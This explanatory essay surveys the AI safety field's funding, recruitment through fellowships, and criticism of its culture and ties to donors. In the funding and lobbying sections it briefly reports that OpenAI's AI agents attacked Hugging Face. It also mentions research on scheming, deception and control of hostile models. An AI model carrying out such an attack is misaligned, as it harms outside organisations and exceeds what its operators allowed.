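The table is only approximate, because large organizations work on several topics. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count under interpretability, though the company also works on alignment training and evaluations. Google DeepMind's 30, including Neel Nanda's interpretability team, count as mixed. Robert Wiblin's estimate that hundreds of people work on mechanistic interpretability is well above the 122 here, perhaps because it includes students and people who study it part-time.

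Even so, the list shows how the field has changed since MIRI's workshops. Only eight people remain under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of ideal agents, which includes the tiling problem. According to McAleese, MIRI stopped being a technical organization in 2024, and his other list includes it as an advocacy group with five people. By one rough estimate, more than 80% of full-time safety researchers now do experiments, mostly on the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

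Organizations that began in 2023 or later had about 243 technical staff in 2025, and 165 of them, or about two-thirds, worked mainly on evaluations or interpretability. Both topics need models worth examining, and governments wanted evaluations in particular. Not all of these staff were new to the field, since METR, for example, grew out of the Alignment Research Center.

Classifying individual projects avoids giving a whole company one topic. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) does this for the projects and mentors listed by the training programmes MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn to do. The lists are therefore a useful guide to where the field may be heading, but a biased guide to its current work. Fellowships last only a few months, so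 mentors have a reason to offer projects that a newcomer can finish in that time, which favours small experiments on existing models over new theories.

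## Who paid for the field and how it recruited

MIRI's income in its 2013 fundraising year was about $1.66 million. In 2025 the largest funders of AI safety together gave more than $500 million. The money still came mostly from people who had made fortunes in technology, and by the end of 2026 a growing share of it depended on the value of AI companies.

### Tallinn and the smaller funds

Jaan Tallinn kept giving after most of MIRI's early donors had become less prominent. Much of his giving since 2019 has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. His priorities include legal limits on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

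SFF asks a changing group of evaluators to judge applications and uses software to combine their recommendations. Lightcone Commons, which the team behind LessWrong started in 2026, offers a similar process to other donors. Unlike investors, who want to be first into a good company, donors have a reason to wait, because if others pay for a good project, they can spend their own money elsewhere. The platform is meant to solve this problem by splitting a project's cost among the donors who want it, in proportion to what each gives in that round. If one gives $8 million in total and another gives $2 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 toward a $100,000 project.

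Individuals and new projects have often relied on smaller funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, typically gives between $5,000 and $200,000. Manifund, a website where every grant is public, made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025.

### Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving

The field's largest funder began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple could have hired their own staff, but Tuna recalls in an account for Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they wanted research other donors could use too. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which has made AI grants since 2015.

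Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, based its reasons for funding the field on effective altruism's way of comparing causes. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI had looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and that other people had found the interest in it weird. By 2025 the probability no longer looked low, and in *A Call for AI Safety Research* Open Philanthropy told applicants that many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade and that such systems might pursue goals nobody had given them.

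One early grant remains controversial. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant bought Open Philanthropy some influence over a young nonprofit, but it also helped a future leader in the race to build advanced AI.

For years, annual spending was modest for a billionaire's foundation. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $50 million on AI safety in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unofficial and not very reliable reference. About $40 million went to technical research, and the organization later admitted that it had spent too slowly. Technical spending passed $140 million in 2025. The bulletin's total for that year is $400 million, but it includes public grants from a programme that also covers other catastrophic risks, along with those from a second programme, and omits undisclosed grants.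 The technical figures are therefore a better guide to growth than the $50 million and $400 million totals.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to signal that it no longer worked mainly for one couple. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work alone that year.

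By one estimate from early 2025, Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organizations got around 80% of their budget from it. If Good Ventures changed its mind, a whole line of work could therefore lose its funding. It had recently stopped funding several kinds of groups and research, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and organizations associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI and LessWrong.

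### The FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened that February and planned to spend at least $100 million within the year on projects meant to improve the long-term future, with AI as one of its main subjects. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It also gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets from which to recommend grants, so money reached people who would not have applied to a foundation.

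FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. Some people had already left jobs or started organizations because they expected the money.

Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 FTX's new managers asked a court to order the center to hand over its records. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help but raised its standards for new grants, because the field now had more people and less money. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

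FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. FTX's administrators sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went toward repaying its customers and other creditors.

### Governments and companies

Governments began funding the field on a large scale after ChatGPT's release. The British taskforce's £100 million was far more than any charity was then giving to a single safety organization, and in 2024 ARIA, a British research agency, started a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy. Berger told Smith that the state institutes have struggled to keep staff, and he sees charities as a way to build expertise that regulators can hire later.

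AI companies fund safety research mostly by employing researchers, but they also give grants to outsiders. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling superhuman AI, and several companies set up a joint fund of a similar size. Some grants come as credits for a company's own product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. The company had just released two such models. Credits let academics run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford but don't cover salaries, and the company chooses the subject.

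The bulletin's figures for the main philanthropic funders give a rough picture of the change from 2025 to 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
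| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

These add up to about $540 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient's share falls from about three-quarters to a little over half. Some money may be counted twice, and several forecasts are guesses. For example, Longview's forecast is simply double what it moved in the first half of the year.

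### Wealth from the AI companies

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The same promise was worth about $38 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches the shares that its 5,300 employees give to charity.

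Little of this money is available yet. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Most of the money has also not been promised to AI safety, and charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors.

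The OpenAI Foundation is even richer on paper. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, but it gave away only about $41 million that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, adds that the foundation has since increased its giving, approving $1 billion in grants in the eight months before December 2026 and paying out several hundred million. Only part of this money is for safety. Of the foundation's three priority programmes, "AI Resilience" is the closest to AI safety, but it also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

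#### The $40 billion a year

People often quote a forecast that AI wealth will add $40 billion a year to philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, attributes it to Berger, but Berger was doing arithmetic on somebody else's model. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published an essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), which counted the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff. Ransohoff arrived at about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, they give

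0.10 × $370 billion = $37 billion a year,

which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion" when Smith asked what philanthropy would look like after the companies' listings. The figure covers every cause these donors might support, from malaria to shrimp welfare. It is not a forecast of spending on AI safety. Fortune (2026) cites a different estimate from Forbes, of roughly $300 billion over several years, again for all causes.

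The spending rate is the weakest part of the calculation. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in eight months equals $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.9% of the assets it reported, less than a tenth of the assumed rate. It would have to sell shares in a private company to spend much faster. The assets are just as uncertain; the Anthropic pledge, for example, tripled in nine months. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will receive.

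If donors gave a quarter of $37 billion to AI safety, the field would receive about $9 billion a year, five times its 2026 total. A quarter is roughly the share the bulletin expects the OpenAI Foundation to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff will give that share, or whether the field could use that much money.

#### Paying critics with the companies' shares

In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million. Eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Redwood helped investigate. Berger told Smith that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. If the next wave of philanthropy comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, independent scrutiny of AI companies becomes what Stan calls "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

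Because donors hold much of their wealth in AI shares, a crash would cut the budgets of outside investigators just as the companies were looking for savings of their own. Donors also have a conflict of interest, since a campaign that persuaded governments to stop the development of more powerful models would probably lower the price of the shares that paid for it. They would not need to forbid such a campaign to discourage it, because grantees can guess what an Anthropic millionaire is likely to want to fund. Some people in effective altruism fear that the new money will go overwhelmingly to technical research that can proceed alongside the companies' work, leaving little for activists who want to end the race between them.

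Coefficient responds in part by denying personal gain. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The transfer removes the motive of private profit but leaves the other incentive, because a nonprofit that holds the shares can still give more away when they rise.

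Another answer is more donors with different views. Coefficient itself has encouraged this. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are often two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar on AI safety, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them. A private foundation can't pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on lobbying, while an individual can support both. But new donors add less independence if they all made their money at the same company.

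Tallinn is the best evidence that a conflict of interest need not decide what a donor does. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet he still funds work on vetoes and speed limits that could cost the company a great deal. But unlike the average new millionaire, he had cared about the risk for more than a decade before his shares were worth much. Selling shares early and holding other assets would make budgets depend less on AI valuations, whatever the donor believes.

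### How people enter the field

In MIRI's early years, most recruits found the subject by reading Yudkowsky. Since then, funders have paid for more deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours, founded in Oxford in 2011, gives free career advice and runs a job board. University groups run reading groups and introduce students to researchers. Kairos, which supports these university groups, had only three employees until the spring of 2026. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, teaches online courses in which small groups discuss assigned readings every week. For many people, the next step is a fellowship, which provides a few months of supervised research with a stipend.

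MATS, which began at Stanford in 2021, is the best-known training program. Applicants say which mentors they want to work with, and many mentors set their own test, such as a small research project over a weekend or two. Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger have both been mentors. Fellows spend about three months in Berkeley or London on one project. They meet their mentor roughly weekly, and a research manager helps them plan and get unstuck. At the end they present their results, and the stronger fellows can continue for another six months or more, often long enough to finish a paper. A mentor who works at an AI company or a nonprofit has watched the fellow do the job, which gives employers better evidence than an interview. Some fellows start organizations instead. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came out of MATS.

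Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applications, a lower rate than Harvard's. This rate exaggerates how hard it is for any one person to get a place, because a keen applicant may apply to ten programmes and count as ten applications. Reviewers with thousands of forms have only minutes for each, so luck affects who gets in. A good candidate for one programme may also be a poor match for the mentors at another.

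#### How many fellows stay

About 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to finish a research fellowship in 2026, roughly twice as many people as Stephen McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organization. Results compiled from several programmes show a similar share.

If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year. Growth of 20% to 30% on McAleese's count of 1,100 would add only 220 to 330. Part of this gap arises because one person may do two fellowships, some programmes are part-time, and a doctoral student who studies safety can count as having stayed without holding one of the jobs McAleese counted. But these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap, which suggests that most 2026 fellows will not find a full-time safety job soon after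 they finish.

There are other reasons to doubt that the 80% figure applies everywhere. MATS is prestigious and lasts months, so its alumni should do better than people who took a short remote course. Alumni who left the field may be less likely to answer a survey. The figure also counts people who would have entered the field anyway, since anyone who beat 97% of applicants already had good prospects. A programme that took less committed people might keep fewer of them in the field but change more careers.

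### Why a crowded field has shortages

Most applicants are young researchers, but employers are mostly short of experienced people. New researchers need someone to suggest problems and notice mistakes, which takes senior researchers away from their own research. Nonprofits with few senior staff therefore hire only juniors who can already work alone. AI makes this worse because it can now do some of the coding and routine experiments that used to justify hiring a beginner. More fellowships for beginners would increase the number of applicants without adding people to supervise them.

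Money could help keep senior people, but nonprofits are competing with AI companies on pay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How philanthropy built, lost and could reclaim the A.I. race* reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have poached staff from the nonprofit EleutherAI, tripling or quadrupling their pay. Research managers are also scarce. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so people who would make average researchers might do more good as managers, but the field gives most of its status to research.

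Operations staff run payroll, hiring and contracts, and without a competent head of operations an organization can't safely double in size. These jobs can attract hundreds of applicants and still stay open. Employers want someone who has run a growing organization and also understands AI safety, but most candidates are committed beginners or experienced managers who know little about the subject. Fellowships rarely help, because they select for research skill. Computer security jobs are also hard to fill. Employers asked for security skills in nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board, but few programmes teach them.

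The shortage of grantmakers gets the most attention, because they are needed to spend the windfall. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three people to investigate grants worth over $140 million a year. By one count, 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work for AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's recruitment appeal of May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that most of this money would go unused without the hire. Coefficient extended the deadline because too few people applied.

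A reader who had evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund, SFF, doubted that Coefficient was short of grantmakers. SFF hires evaluators for only a month or two, and they still give away millions. The reader could also name five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient answered that such an organization might want money from someone else, might have had a recent grant, might have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's standard, or might be waiting in the queue. Only the last of these is directly a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient also said that its new staff would probably spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

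If that answer is right, the field is short of founders as well as grantmakers. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had earlier also blamed slow hiring, but said he and his colleagues were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. The shortage also depends on whom employers will consider. Coefficient said it often hires people straight from university for general roles, and another reader pointed out that the people it gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

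## Criticism of the field's culture and boundaries

AI safety grew through its own forums, fellowships and donors. Social scientists, AI ethics researchers and some safety researchers have argued that these also sheltered the field's ideas from outside scrutiny. By 2026 the AI industry's political allies were making a version of the same argument.

### A study of the field's culture

The main study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which Shazeda Ahmed wrote with four colleagues at Princeton. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. In an interview with Hendrix (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024), Ahmed recalled that she had met people with AI safety ideas for years at events around Berkeley, and that they were close-knit but outside the mainstream. In 2022 she wanted to see what Sam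 Bankman-Fried's money would do for them.

Ahmed said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the researchers began with the people and projects that the FTX Future Fund supported. They then examined career advice, online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others had merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The researchers describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. As people like this student move into companies, universities and policy organizations, the community's ideas reach governments and the press.

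Some recipients of the money did not share the beliefs. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching, and Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors regarded this as an ordinary grant.

Much of this would describe any young science, since physicists also have reading lists, prizes and patrons. Because the researchers started from one donor's grantees, they were also likely to find a connected group and miss many university researchers outside it, as McAleese did in his count. The study is most useful on how the community's beliefs spread, and it does not settle whether they are true.

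Safety researchers seem to have said little in response to the study itself. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on a forum that many of them use, the comments were about formatting and how hard it was to find the main point. Safety researchers have responded at more length to the general criticism that the field is insular, and some of them agree with it.

The critics also had trouble with peer review. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too general. The contributors reviewed one another's work in a process one editor called "supportive". This may have been fair to papers that computer scientists disliked, but it resembles what the critics object to in AI safety.

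The same issue contained a more hostile paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement. They group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of why the leading AI companies exist, because their founders took the goal of superintelligence from this movement. The early history of DeepMind and OpenAI largely supports the point about founders. But the origin of a worry is little evidence of whether it is correct, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to share this one after careers in mainstream machine learning.

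### The quarrel with AI ethics

AI ethics is the study of harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. It grew out of research on systems already in use, including a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Many of its researchers think that talk of human extinction takes attention and money away from these harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from safety researchers that ethicists ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to change in a model.

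Some safety advocates have made the quarrel worse. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Asked about dangers Gebru had described, Hinton said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, took the opposite view at the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, describing a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs and asking, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) treats this as a question about whose safety people mean, and notes that a model could satisfy a law against mass-casualty disasters and still discriminate.

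The journal *Nature* made the distraction argument in a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replied with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This principle is a good reason to study extinction risks, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a fixed budget between an uncertain catastrophe and a harm that is already happening.

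#### Evidence on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of the distraction claim on the public, three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from the immediate harms. However, the experiments measured individuals' worries, while the critics are mainly concerned with what institutions do.

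Silva counted papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, using language models to classify 69,290 titles and abstracts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety papers came to outnumber ethics papers at these conferences, but the share of papers on ethics did not fall. Research on catastrophe was too rare there to crowd out other work. Of the 2,182 safety papers from these years, 72% were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training, and only 28 papers were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling a model that might be hostile.

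Silva's main finding is that only eight of the safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the classifier was instructed to count most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. Silva therefore also checked how all 254 papers focused on race described the harm, whatever their category, and only three used the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Because these methods are meant to make models safer, safety researchers have a reason to read such papers even if they care only about whether their methods work.

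The distraction argument is more convincing about rules than about research. AI companies' frameworks for judging when a model is too dangerous mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Silva, most have no threshold for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as partial exceptions. Companies may address discrimination in other policies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, point to the influence of people who warn about extinction, such as Bengio, who in 2024 became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. But when Britain's institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, it also dropped "safety" from its name, so worry about extinction is a poor explanation for its decision to drop bias.

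### How the two groups deal with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which safety and ethics researchers respond to the conflict:

- **Radical confrontation:** they try to discredit the other side, for example by treating its founders as malicious or its problems as trivial.
- **Disengagement:** they avoid the disagreement, often by saying that they just want to do technical work.
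- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** they share conferences and divide up the topics, but never discuss how fairness and alignment affect each other.
- **Critical bridging:** they state where they disagree and work together on problems that both groups have.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for problems shared by AI safety and AI ethics in 3,550 papers, about half from each field. Researchers in both fields worry about misleading benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and models that nobody can explain, but they often want different things from a solution. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps someone challenge a decision about them, while a safety researcher may want to find the part of the network that produced the decision.

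The two literatures may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two abstracts with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years, mostly because safety papers moved toward ethics. This could reflect common interests, but the researchers warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all abstracts sound alike.

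#### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords in the papers to label each author as a safety or ethics researcher. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, and describe the divide as a structural "schism".

The evidence for a schism is weaker than this figure suggests. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper's keywords count toward both of their labels, so they tend to get the same label even if they have no preference for working within their own group. More than half of the 4,564 authors in the network were also labelled "mixed" because their papers had keywords from both fields.

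Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way scientists collaborate in general, with a few very prolific authors linking everyone else. Path length is a better sign of separation and shows a real but modest gap, with only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

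Differences in method may keep safety and ethics researchers apart more than hostility does. About 1% of the safety papers in Silva's count studied people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research with human subjects was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and worked with other disciplines less often. The main obstacles were limited time, money and access to participants. The team recruited largely through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so researchers elsewhere may be further apart.

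### Insularity and peer review

Transformer published one of the fullest accounts of the field's insularity. Safety researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some live, date and socialize almost entirely within the field. Many depend on a few donors connected to effective altruism. Staff move between the AI companies, the nonprofits that test their models and the organizations that pay for the testing. Paul Christiano, for example, moved from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the American government's institute, and was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

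Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith. The more serious worry is that friends who read the same things may mistake agreement for evidence. Summerfield and colleagues had also described this danger in their comparison with ape-language research. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't follow the academic literature. Outsiders also find it difficult to participate in the Alignment Forum, because they have to earn "significant trust" from existing members to join, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

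David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

The best argument for publishing AI safety research on forums instead of in peer-reviewed venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". A good forum post may get detailed criticism within hours. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to spend much of that time on a journal's revisions. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many used ChatGPT to do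 their reviews that a leading conference published a warning against it.

This is a better reason to publish before review than to skip review altogether. Other machine learning researchers post a preprint first and submit it to a conference later. Many safety researchers now do the same, as the 1,282 conference papers from 2025 show. The charge of skipping review fits some topics much better than others. Silva counted 761 papers on interpretability and 14 on scheming, a topic on which the public case for alarm partly depends.

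Research at companies goes through a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Independent forums have other faults, but they have an advantage in this respect.

Transformer, which published a leading critique of the field's dependence on a few donors, discloses that Coefficient Giving, one of those donors, is its main funder. The article criticizes Coefficient's own circle, which is some evidence that the funder tolerates criticism, but its funding is also an example of the dependence it criticizes.

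### A code of norms for alignment research

Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks with mixed panels of reviewers, and benchmarks that require a model to resist attacks and treat groups fairly at the same time. The most detailed proposal for improving the evidence itself comes from Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that an ordinary AI paper has to establish what a system can do, whereas a safety paper has to support a claim that something will never happen, which is much harder. The proposed code has eight principles, covering openness, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, care of data and models, red-teaming, uncertainty and relevance to decisions. Its demands rise with the stakes:

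| What the paper offers | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experiments meant to guide research | Set the analysis plan in advance, report failures and supply what others need to repeat the work |
| A claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or an attempt by others to break the result, a red-team report and an audit of uncertainty |
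| A claim used to justify releasing a model or making policy | All eight principles, with exceptions only for documented hazards |

If a company reported that a new kind of training stops its model from deceiving people, another team would have to repeat the experiment or try to defeat the training. The paper would describe which attacks the testers tried and which succeeded, what evidence would prove the claim wrong, and what the result does not imply. If publishing some material could help criminals, the company could share it only with approved testers. A committee that included an outsider would sign a public note explaining why the material was withheld and when that decision would be reconsidered.

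Navaie tried out measures of current practice on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only one met the standard for openness, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie used is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 28%, with *z* = 1.96.

Independent checks could therefore still exist for about a quarter of alignment papers. Navaie did all the coding alone, so the pilot doesn't meet the code's own standard of verification, and a larger study with a second coder is under way. The pilot also has no comparison group, and replications are uncommon in the rest of AI research too, so the result does not establish that alignment researchers are worse than other AI researchers.

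The main obstacle is time. Each independent replication occupies experienced researchers, who are already scarce, and a team that follows the code when its rivals do not will publish more slowly than they do. Navaie recognizes this and hopes that journals and funders will require everyone to follow the code. The requirement for outside verification seems the most valuable, because researchers can satisfy most of the others by themselves. For example, outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack.

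### The attack on a "doomer" lobby

In 2026, super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump made the field's close ties a campaign issue. They called safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

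The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) gives the fullest version of this criticism. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which companies commission tests, safety organizations publish alarming results, donors subsidize journalists who report them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more testers and regulators. It compares the testers to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation, and fears that the testers will control what AI systems may say.

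Parts of this criticism are accurate. Some of the field's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic, and donors subsidize journalism about AI risk, including the publication Transformer. They also pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. All the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own channel got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Viewers deserve to know who paid for such videos, just as they would if an oil company had paid for them.

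Safety advocates do not seem to form a single lobby, since they disagree about whether to work with AI companies at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies". OpenAI endorsed the July letter on slowing AI development but also backed a super PAC that attacked "doomers". OpenAI also attributed the year's most alarming incident, the attack on Hugging Face, to its own models, so safety groups did not invent it.

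Much of the remaining criticism is guilt by association. Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organization that gets much of its money from the US government. Neither fact affects whether METR's tests are sound. The fear of censorship is also a weak objection to tests for hacking or biological weapons, which don't measure a model's politics. Who decides what counts as "aligned" is a fair question, and AI ethics researchers have asked it for years.

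The campaign became more bitter in the spring of 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could channel people's fear and anger into political action. One attacker's reading is poor evidence of how most people react to warnings, and companies that call their own products potentially catastrophic have spread the same fear. But advocates who tell the public that everyone may die have reason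 to suggest peaceful and useful ways to respond.

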